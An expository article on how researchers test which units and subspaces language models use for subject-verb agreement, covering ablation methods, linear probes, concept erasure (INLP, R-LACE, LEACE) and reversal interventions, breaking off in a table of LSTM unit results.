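# Ablating units and subspaces to test what language models rely on for grammatical agreement

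## What does it mean for a language model to rely on a feature for agreement?

Subject-verb agreement means that a verb's form matches its subject in number, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". The subject need not be next to the verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb.

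A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Some models, such as BERT, do this for a gap in the middle of a sentence instead. A model that reliably gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet" must have kept the plural of "keys" somewhere in its internal state while it processed three more words. To find out where and in what form, researchers remove part of that state and check whether the model now gets the verb wrong. Agreement is convenient for this test because there are two possible answers, the grammar almost always settles which is right, and the right one depends on a single feature with two values, singular and plural.

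### The task and its score

The test goes back to Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. The model receives the sentence up to the verb, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the two verb forms. Agreement accuracy is the share of sentences in which

$$P(\text{correct form} \mid \text{context}) > P(\text{wrong form} \mid \text{context}).$$

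Only the order of the two numbers counts. Both may be tiny, and the model's actual first choice may be some third word.

Most sentences make the test too easy because the subject is the only noun near the verb. Hard sentences contain an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) built sentences in four conditions, named for the number of the subject and then of the intervening noun (S for singular, P for plural). The table gives the accuracy three simple rules would reach in each condition.

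| Condition | Context | Correct verb | Agree with the subject | Agree with the latest noun | Always choose "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | the key to the cabinet | is | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SP | the key to the cabinets | is | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| PS | the keys to the cabinet | are | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| PP | the keys to the cabinets | are | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | | | 100% | 50% | 50% |

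Random guessing between two verb forms averages 50%, but so do two of these rules, which involve no guessing. We therefore can't tell much about what a model is doing from an average near 50%, and need to look at its scores in each condition. A score far below 50% in one condition cannot come from missing information plus random guessing. The model is systematically giving the higher probability to the verb form with the wrong number, either because it follows the wrong noun or because it has a general preference for one form.

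Real models pass through both of these states. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small Pythia language models (14 to 410 million parameters) through training. At first the models assigned "is" a higher probability than "are" almost everywhere, so accuracy was high for singular subjects and low for plural ones. Then accuracy rose sharply in PP, did not rise in PS, and fell in SP, roughly as expected if the verb agreed with the latest noun. All the conditions improved only after that. Accuracy averaged over the conditions rose slowly and smoothly.

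In all four conditions, however, the subject is also the first noun of the sentence, so a model that always agreed with the first noun would score 100%. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, fixed this by putting a prepositional phrase before the subject as well as after it, in phrases like "near the doors the key to the cabinets". Here, agreeing with either the first noun or the latest noun gives the wrong verb form.

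### What the early tests found

Linzen and colleagues worked with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design of the time. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a running memory, stored as a list of numbers, at each word. Learned gates control how much of the old content stays, how much of the new word enters and how much passes on to the output. This kind of list is called a hidden vector, and each position in it is a unit, or neuron. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a separate hidden vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the running vector at each position, which is called the residual stream. Information about "keys" reaches the verb's position through attention, which copies information from one position to another.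 The base version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 units in each vector.

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM with 50 units to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. It erred in 0.83% of the test cases, and in 17.6% of those with four attractors in a row. A version that saw only the common nouns of each sentence erred in 4.2%, which shows that few natural sentences require syntax to predict the verb's number. An LSTM trained to predict the next word erred in 6.78% of cases and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A far larger language model from Google, with 8,192 units in each of two layers, still erred in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to learn agreement.

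That conclusion lasted about two years. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained LSTMs on next-word prediction in four languages and tuned them more carefully. On the 2016 sentences, their English model clearly beat the Google model and came close to the LSTM trained directly on number.

They also tested whether the models were relying on meaning instead of number. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could pick "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not, without using the number of the subject. So they replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection, which kept the grammar and number but removed the meaning. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". English accuracy went from 81.0%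 on the original sentences to 74.1% on the nonsense ones, and Italian accuracy from 92.1% to 85.5%. Italian speakers' accuracy dropped by a similar amount on the same material, from 94.5% to 88.4%. A model that counts five-word sequences fell to 43.4% on the English nonsense. The English figures rest on only 41 original sentences from two constructions, so the exact size of the gap is not very reliable. Still, most of the LSTMs' accuracy evidently did not depend on what the words mean.

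Current models rarely get plain agreement wrong. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and Bisazza, 2025) compared the probabilities of whole sentences that differ in one agreeing word and reported English accuracies of 99.5% for OLMo2-32B, 99.0% for Llama3-70B and 98.6% for Gemma3-27B, all before any chat training. Attractors still have an effect, at least in smaller models. People find "the key to the cabinets were rusty" less jarring than "the key to the cabinet were rusty", and *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) found the same effect in eleven transformers of up to 4 billion parameters. After a singular subject, a plural noun in between lowered the surprisal (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability) of the wrong plural verb by 2.4 bits, making that verb about five times as probable.

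Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, give perhaps the best recent evidence that number in these models is more than a record of which nouns occur with which verbs. They added two invented nouns to the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. Training changed only the new nouns' input vectors, and in one condition the only cue to which noun was plural was whether its pictures showed one creature or several. Agreement accuracy with these nouns was above chance with zero to three attractors, but fell as attractors were added.

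### Why decoding does not show use

All of this treats the model as a closed box. The oldest way of looking inside is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a feature from hidden vectors. For number, with hidden vector $\mathbf{r}$, it has the form

$$p(\text{singular} \mid \mathbf{r}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + b),$$

where training sets the direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself stays fixed. If the probe does well on new sentences, then a flat boundary in the space of hidden vectors separates singular from plural, and number is linearly decodable.

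Being able to read a feature out of a model's vectors does not show that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this with a control in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with singular subjects, so subject number could not help with the task. They then trained a classifier (a small neural network, not a linear probe) to read subject number out of the final sentence vectors. For one bidirectional LSTM, the classifier reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, where chance is 50%.

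Much of that number information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, both figures dropped to about 69% but remained practically equal. In an artificial version of the task, the researchers inserted the letter "c" as noise into a random half of the strings, and a classifier could still detect it well above chance. None of these networks was a language model, and number is useful to a language model because it helps predict verbs. But the same logic applies to language models, since networks retain information that their task doesn't require and a probe can still detect it.

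A probe may also detect something other than the feature it was trained to predict. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that recovers grammatical category with 85% accuracy, perhaps only because the vectors identify individual words. Similarly, a number probe could score well by memorising which nouns are plural, unless it is tested on nouns that weren't in its training data.

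How well a probe decodes a feature and how much that feature affects the model's output can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 study of image transformers that count objects, found that a probe could read the count accurately from final-layer vectors, even though swapping them for vectors from another image no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, but probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. Inspecting a probe's weights therefore cannot replace intervening on the model.

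Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, supplied useful names for the distinction. A functional encoding is one that the model uses in its predictions. A spurious encoding is one that a probe can read but the model does not use. One model may well contain both for the same feature. To use number at all, a model must have the information somewhere in its vectors, so decodability is a necessary condition for use. It is not a sufficient one. (A failed linear probe does not prove absence either, since the model may read the feature in a way that no flat boundary captures.)

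### The inference behind ablation

Ablating a unit or a subspace (all combinations of a few directions in the space of hidden vectors) means replacing its value with one that carries no information about the current input. The crudest way to ablate a unit is to set it to zero. Lasri and colleagues reason that if a task can't be solved without a feature, a model that solves the task must be using some encoding of that feature. If a candidate encoding is functional, meaning that the model uses it, removing it should lower accuracy on the task.

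Just as importantly, the prediction requires behaviour that does not need the feature to survive. A model that has lost only number should still predict a verb after "the keys to the cabinet" and still favour verbs whose meanings suit keys. If it produces gibberish instead, its agreement errors are not evidence that it relied on number, because almost any severe enough damage would have caused them.

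Accuracy after a clean removal of number information need not be 50% in every condition. With no number information left, a model may default to the more frequent verb form, and then it scores high for one subject number and low for the other. Alternatively, some other trace of number may survive and determine the verb. When Lakretz and colleagues set one particular unit of an English LSTM to zero, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near Pat greet" dropped from 68.9% to 39.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. In about six sentences out of ten, the model now gave a higher probability to the singular verb, which matches "Pat".

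"The model relies on number" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the model encodes grammatical number, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the hidden vectors. A probe is enough to test this, without any intervention on the model.

A stronger claim is that the encoding affects the output, so that changing it changes the probabilities of the verb forms. Studdiford and Misra tested this in Qwen3-VL by altering hidden vectors along directions associated with number and measuring how far the odds moved from the original verb form to the other. On average, all four of the methods they tried shifted the odds toward the other form, including one that only added or subtracted the direction of a linear probe. This shows that altering hidden vectors along a direction found by decoding can affect the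 output, but not that the model normally depends on that direction.

A language model relies on a feature for agreement if it fails at agreement without its encoding of that feature. Ablation tests this by removing the encoding, and the result always depends on the set of sentences used. For example, removing a unit may make the model fail when five words separate the subject and verb but have no effect when they are adjacent.

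Finally, an encoding may be sufficient to set the output. Researchers can test this by changing the encoding from plural to singular, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the model now rates "is" as more probable than "are". A shift in the odds is not enough. If a model rates "are" nine times as probable as "is" before the intervention and three times as probable after it, the odds have clearly shifted towards the singular, by a factor of three, but the model still rates "are" as more probable.

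A feature can also be sufficient without being necessary. If a network holds two copies of the subject's number and either one is enough to produce the correct verb form, removing one copy doesn't affect agreement, so neither is necessary by itself. Reversing one copy might still flip the verb's number if that copy influences the output more than the other does.

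## How is a unit or a subspace removed?

A trained network cannot run without a value for every unit, because the weights after the unit multiply that value. Experimenters therefore remove a unit by overwriting its value while the model runs. The drop in agreement accuracy can depend as much on the replacement value as on the loss of the original.

### Overwriting a single unit

Suppose a unit is 0 after a singular subject and 1 after a plural one. Zero ablation, which Lakretz and colleagues used on units of their LSTM, sets it to 0 in every sentence, so the unit's value changes only when the subject is plural. If the model uses the unit to choose the verb form, accuracy drops sharply for plural subjects and stays the same for singular ones, and an experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that the unit handles only plurals.

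Mean ablation sets the unit to its average over the test sentences, here 0.5. This value favours neither singular nor plural, but the unit never takes it in normal use. Resample ablation replaces the unit's value with the one it has in another sentence, drawn at random. The unit does take such values in normal use, but half the time the value comes from a sentence with the other grammatical number. If the verb depended on this unit alone, the model would pick the wrong form about half the time, with its usual confidence.

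In all three methods, the replacement is independent of the current sentence. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this total ablation and distinguish two ways it can worsen the model's performance. Deletion, the intended effect, removes the information that the original value held about the input. Spoofing inserts false information. This may make the model process the sentence as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with information elsewhere in the network, for example when a resampled unit signals "singular" while its neighbours signal "plural". Training never produced that combination, so the later weights have not been adjusted to give sensible outputs for it. In such a state, which researchers call off-distribution, the model may get the verb wrong even if the ablated unit had little to do with number.

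Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's attempt to keep spoofing small. It replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on input $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. No other total ablation can do less damage. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. Since the best constant reveals nothing about the input either, any extra loss under another method must come from spoofing.

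They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, a transformer from 2019, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the last column of the table gives the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each method.

| Method | Replacement | Effect on the example unit | Optimal loss as a share of this method's |
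|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | always signals "singular" | 11.1% |
| Mean | average over the test inputs | 0.5, which never occurs normally | 33.0% |
| Resample | value from a random other input | "singular" or "plural" by chance | 17.7% |

So for a typical component, roughly nine tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. The test covered attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks on a task about names, so the shares could be quite different for single units and agreement. This finding is still a good reason to distrust results based on zeroing alone.

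The optimal constant isn't perfectly neutral either, as Li and Janson acknowledge, because any value a component can take may convey information. The constant also depends on the test set. If 80% of the sentences had singular subjects, the best constant for the example unit would probably be close to its singular value, and the ablation would again mostly harm performance on sentences with plural subjects.

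Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from a closely matched input instead. In the name task, the matched sentence had the same wording but with other names chosen at random, which keeps most of the context consistent. Optimal ablation ranked the components of GPT-2-small much as counterfactual ablation did (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation). The equivalent for agreement would be to run the same sentence with the subject's number drawn at random. Always taking the value from the sentence with the opposite number would be reversal, because the replacement would then be fully informative about the subject's number.

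### From a unit to a direction

A network may spread grammatical number over many units, each of which also encodes other information. Ablating one unit at a time may then have almost no effect, while ablating all of them also destroys the other information. Zeroing a unit is a special case of removing a subspace, in which the subspace is that unit's coordinate axis. The more general method can target the directions that encode number, even when they don't line up with individual units.

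Write the hidden vector as $\mathbf{h}$ and let $\mathbf{e}_1 = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$ be the direction of the first unit's axis. The value of the first unit is the dot product $\mathbf{e}_1 \cdot \mathbf{h}$, so setting it to zero amounts to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{e}_1 \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{e}_1 .$$

This is a projection: it moves the vector along the first axis until it has no component left on that axis, and changes nothing perpendicular to it. The formula works equally well for any direction $\mathbf{w}$ of length 1:

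$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w}.$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $\mathbf{w}$ gives $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} = 0$. A probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ now has the same output for every sentence, set only by its offset. To remove a subspace spanned by several mutually perpendicular directions, the experimenter subtracts one such term for each direction.

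A model with two units is enough to see the difference. Let $\mathbf{h} = (3, 1)$, and let a linear probe for number have the weights $\mathbf{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and no offset, with positive readings meaning plural. The probe reads $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. Zeroing the first unit gives $(0, 1)$, and the probe still reads 0.8 because it also puts weight on the second unit. Projecting along $\mathbf{w}$ instead gives

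$$(3, 1) - 2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, -1.08),$$

which the probe reads as exactly 0. Both units have changed, and neither is zero.

The projection shares a weakness with zero ablation. It sets $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ to 0 for every vector, and 0 may be far from any normal value if the vectors are not centred on the origin. Subtracting $\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\big)\,\mathbf{w}$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average hidden vector, sets $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ to its average value instead, which corresponds to mean ablation.

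### Finding a direction to erase

The result depends on the choice of $\mathbf{w}$. The obvious candidate is the weight vector of a trained probe. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used it in *Null It Out* to build iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the most widely used erasure method. They mainly aimed to remove gender from word vectors and classifier inputs. For a two-valued feature, the algorithm works as follows.

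1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the hidden vectors.
2. Project every vector along the classifier's weight vector, so that this classifier becomes useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and project along its weights too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more frequent value.

Each direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so every round removes one more dimension from the vectors. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) then used INLP as an ablation on BERT, to test whether it predicts words less well after a linguistic property is removed. They stopped once the newest classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common class.

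A single round is usually not enough, even for a feature with two values, and we can see why in the two-unit model. Suppose a plural subject adds 4.33 to the first unit and a singular subject subtracts 4.33, while number doesn't affect the second unit. Another property of the sentence, perhaps the noun's frequency, adds $n$ to the first unit and $-0.75n$ to the second, where $n$ is unrelated to number and averages zero. The vector $(3, 1)$ then comes from a plural subject with $n = -1.33$.

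In this model the probe $(0.6, 0.8)$ separates plurals from singulars perfectly. The disturbance adds $0.6n$ to the probe's reading through the first unit and $-0.6n$ through the second, so it cancels, and the reading is 2.6 for every plural and $-2.6$ for every singular. The probe's larger weight is on the second unit, which contains no information about number, because the weight there cancels the disturbance from the first unit.

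Removing the component along $\mathbf{w}$ moves the average plural vector from $(4.33, 0)$ to $(2.77, -2.08)$ and the average singular vector to $(-2.77, 2.08)$. The distance between the two averages shrinks by only a fifth, from 8.67 to 6.93, and a second probe can use the remaining difference. Removing that probe's direction as well eliminates the difference, but only because removing two directions from a two-unit model reduces every vector to $(0, 0)$.

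Real models have more units, but the mechanism is the same. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) works it out exactly for linear regression. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in $\mathbf{y}$, the best predictor has the weights $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf{y}$, and INLP removes this direction first. It generally differs from $X^\top\mathbf{y}$, the covariance between vectors and labels, which is the direction whose removal makes prediction impossible. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) identifies a further problem with support vector machines, the classifiers INLP usually relies on. Their boundary depends mainly on the vectors near it, so the direction INLP removes depends little on where most of each class lies.

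Their own remedy, mean projection, needs no classifier. It averages the vectors of each class, takes the difference

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{plural}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{singular}},$$

scales it to length 1 and projects along it once. Afterwards the two classes have the same average. In the example, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ points along the first axis, so mean projection comes down to zeroing the first unit. The 0.8 that the probe still reads from $(0, 1)$ is then no trace of number. It is the disturbance, which the first unit no longer cancels.

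Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated INLP's gender experiments on GloVe word vectors (fixed vectors, one per word). One mean projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 INLP projections and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP did better on some measures, such as agreement with human judgements of word similarity, but adding random projections after the mean projection produced the same improvements. They were therefore probably a side effect of removing many directions and had little to do with gender.

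R-LACE, the method Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues proposed, keeps the trained classifier but makes the projection compete with it:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\theta}} \max_{P} \sum_{i} \ell\big(y_i,\, \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top P\,\mathbf{h}_i)\big).$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ holds the classifier's weights, $\ell$ is its prediction error, and $P$ is a projection that removes a fixed number of directions, $k$. The algorithm alternates between updating the classifier to lower its error under the current projection and updating the projection to raise the current classifier's error. Projections of a fixed rank are hard to search over because the average of two different ones is not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches the larger set of all such averages, moves back into that set after every step, and ends up close to a proper projection in practice.

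For the comparison with INLP, the researchers took BERT's vectors for short biographies, reduced them to 300 dimensions, and erased the gender of the person described. They then tested how well linear classifiers could predict gender, which should become impossible, and profession, which should remain predictable.

| Erasure from BERT vectors | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
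|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Majority guess | | 53.5% | 30.0% |

In 2020, INLP's inventors inferred from the many rounds it needed that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. The later result casts doubt on that inference. The number of directions INLP removes measures how badly its directions fit the feature, and is weak evidence of how many dimensions the feature occupies. The same caution applies to the 36 and 22 directions that Elazar and colleagues removed from BERT's 768-unit vectors for two yes-or-no features, whether a word starts a phrase and whether it ends one.

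### What LEACE guarantees

R-LACE finds its direction by trial and error, and whether any probe could still recover the feature has to be tested. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, answers that question with a proof. The proof relies on the fact that a trained linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average vectors.

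If the average vector for singular sentences equals the average vector for plural ones, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant output. A linear probe gives each vector a score $\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$. Because the score is linear, its average over each class equals the score of that class's average vector, so both classes have the same average score. The loss functions used to train probes are convex, meaning that they curve upwards, so the average loss over a class is never less than the loss at its average score. A probe that ignored its input and always output the shared average score would therefore do at least as well. Conversely, if no linear probe improves on a constant under the standard cross-entropy loss, the class averages must be equal.

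Erasing grammatical number therefore requires removing only one direction. Singular and plural each have an average vector, and a linear map that sends the difference between them to zero makes the averages equal. A feature with $k$ values takes up to $k-1$ directions. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

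Mean projection satisfies the condition too, so it comes with the same guarantee. What LEACE adds is that it makes the smallest change that will do, on average over the data. The formula is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}^{+}\,\mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{W}\,(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

The LEACE formula, read from right to left, first subtracts the average vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ then whitens the result, stretching and rotating the space until every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. $\mathbf{P}$ keeps only the part that correlates with the feature, $\mathbf{W}^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of erasure in shared embeddings, notes that for a two-valued feature this removes at most one direction in the whitened space.

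For two values, the formula simplifies to something easier to picture:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}}\;\boldsymbol{\delta},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the weight vector of the best least-squares probe and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is again the difference between the class averages. The vector moves along $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and the probe determines how far. In the two-unit example $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is zero, the probe reads 2.6, and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is $0.6 \times 8.67 = 5.2$. LEACE therefore subtracts half of $(8.67, 0)$ and turns $(3, 1)$ into $(-1.33, 1)$. That is exactly $(n, -0.75n)$, the vector without the contribution of number and with the disturbance intact. Mean projection would have left $(0, 1)$ and wiped the disturbance from the first unit as well.

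Mathematicians call this an oblique projection, because the vector no longer moves perpendicular to the subspace it lands on. The condition fixes only which direction must be removed, so LEACE can choose the subspace on which the vectors end up. Earlier work had assumed that perpendicular projections do the least damage, since they move a point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but that reasoning doesn't settle the matter when the subspace can also be chosen.

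The guarantee covers a linear probe's average loss over the data, but not its accuracy. Suppose a unit is $+1$ in nine out of ten plural sentences and $-9$ in the tenth, and $-1$ in nine out of ten singular sentences and $+9$ in the tenth. Both averages are zero, so no linear probe can lower its loss by using the unit, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the sentences correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about the chance that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. That chance is 81% in this example, compared with 50% for an uninformative score. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already identified outliers as the weakness of mean projection and proposed a version based on a multidimensional median, which is too slow to compute exactly for vectors of this size.

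In practice, probes can still do slightly better than the majority guess after erasure. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) erased 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags from BERT. New probes reached 16.7% accuracy after mean projection and 16.3% after LEACE, compared with 13.2% for the majority guess. The gap between loss and accuracy could explain this, as could the fact that an eraser fitted on one sample only approximately equalises the averages in another.

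A larger limitation is that the guarantee covers only linear probes. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still managed 85.0%. After R-LACE, the neural network's accuracy was above 90%. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so in principle they could use information that linear erasure leaves behind.

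### One layer or all of them

The experimenter must also choose where in the model to apply the eraser. Elazar and colleagues changed the vectors at one layer and let the rest of the model run as usual. In a transformer, this may leave other copies of the feature untouched. For example, if the experimenter erases number only at the position of "keys" after attention has already copied it to a later word, the verb's position can still receive it from that word.

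Belrose and colleagues instead applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Fitting all the erasers on the intact model and switching them on together may not work, because each eraser changes the vectors that reach the next layer. So they fitted the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, each on vectors already changed by the earlier erasers. INLP removes too much to be used this way, and it reduces a transformer's output to gibberish when applied to several layers at once.

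At this scale the difference between oblique and perpendicular projection becomes large. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, a perpendicular method that is mathematically the same as mean projection when the feature has two values. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. Using SAL alone would have greatly overstated how much the model depends on part of speech. But when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased features from BERT's vectors for amnesic probing, mean projection and LEACE performed about equally well. They recommend starting with mean projection, which takes less computation, and adding LEACE if the control results look suspicious.

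Since LEACE, work on removal methods has shifted its focus from removing less to choosing what to protect. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups the methods into predictive ones, which search with a classifier (INLP and R-LACE), and covariance-based ones, which compute the answer from the statistics of the data (LEACE and the newer SPLINCE). SPLINCE meets the same condition as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the vectors and a second label that the task depends on. For agreement, that label cannot be the verb form, because the verb form follows from the subject's number and SPLINCE would have to preserve the same covariance it is meant to delete. It could still protect something else, such as tense.

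### Reversing instead of erasing

To test whether an encoding is sufficient to set the verb, the experimenter pushes the vector past zero and out the other side:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - a\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w}.$$

The probe's reading becomes $(1-a)(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h})$. With $a = 1$, the reading is zero, which is erasure. With $a = 2$, the reading changes sign but keeps its size, so the new vector is the mirror image of the old one. Larger values of $a$ move the vector further out on the opposite side.

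Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced the mirror-image intervention in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. They called it AlterRep and used it to change whether BERT's vectors encode a word as inside a relative clause. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) adapted it to reverse the subject's number, using the form given above. Both teams took their directions from INLP and subtracted one term for each direction.

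The two versions differ when there are several directions. Hao and Linzen's formula flips the vector's coordinate on every direction. But INLP's later classifiers can be weak, and some will misclassify a given sentence even before the intervention. If the coordinate on one of eight directions already indicates singular for a plural subject, flipping it pushes it back towards plural. AlterRep avoids this by fixing the sign in advance, so it flips only the coordinates that don't already match the target number and stretches the rest. The strength parameters are also on different scales. Where AlterRep flips a coordinate, its setting of 4 multiplies the coordinate by $-4$, which corresponds to $a = 5$ in Hao and Linzen's formula.

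Mirroring the vector from the two-unit example gives $(3,1) - 5.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.12, -3.16)$. Suppose the model uses only the first unit to choose its verb, which is plural if the unit is positive and singular if the unit is negative. The table shows what reaches the probe and what reaches the model after each intervention.

| Intervention | Resulting vector | Probe's reading | First unit, which sets the verb |
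|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 3 |
| Zero the first unit | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Erase along the probe's weights ($a=1$) | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | 1.44 |
| LEACE | (−1.33, 1) | 0 | −1.33 |
| Mirror along the probe's weights ($a=2$) | (−0.12, −3.16) | −2.6 | −0.12 |

Erasing the probe's direction reduces the probe's output from a confident "plural" to zero, but the model still writes "are". An experimenter who stopped there might conclude that the model doesn't use number, even though only number and noise determine the verb in this model. LEACE also reduces the probe's output to zero, but it leaves only the disturbance $n$ in the first unit. The verb is then singular for this sentence and plural for others, regardless of the subject.

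Mirroring flips the verb here, but only barely, and only because $n$ happens to be negative. For an average plural subject, the first unit would go from 4.33 to 1.21, which is still on the plural side, and $a$ would have to exceed about 2.8 to flip the verb. Hao and Linzen tried values of 2, 3 and 5 on BERT. If a reversal works only at the higher values, the direction may be only partly aligned with the one the model uses. Higher values also create off-distribution states, the same problem that makes zeroed units hard to interpret. At $a = 5$, the probe's output in the example is $-10.4$, four times as far from zero as for any normal vector.

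## Which units do LSTMs need for long-distance agreement?

In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues used the simplest kind of ablation, setting one unit at a time to zero, to give the first detailed account of how a language model tracks a subject's number until it reaches the verb. They studied the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia a year earlier, which has two layers of 650 units each.

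### Two units out of 1,300

Natural sentences differ in many ways at once, so Lakretz and colleagues generated their own from seven templates. They filled each template with words drawn at random from small pools, such as 20 nouns and 15 verbs, and generated 600 sentences per condition. In the easiest template, the verb directly follows the subject, as in "the boy greets the guy". Three others put only adverbs between the subject and the verb, and the last three put a prepositional phrase there, containing either a name ("near Pat") or a noun ("near the car").

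They then zeroed each unit in turn and reran the tests. Two units stood out, 776 and 988, both in the second layer. The table shows agreement accuracy for some of the conditions, with a dash where the drop in accuracy was under 10%.

| Sentences | Condition | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | S | 100% | – | – |
| the boys greet | P | 100% | – | – |
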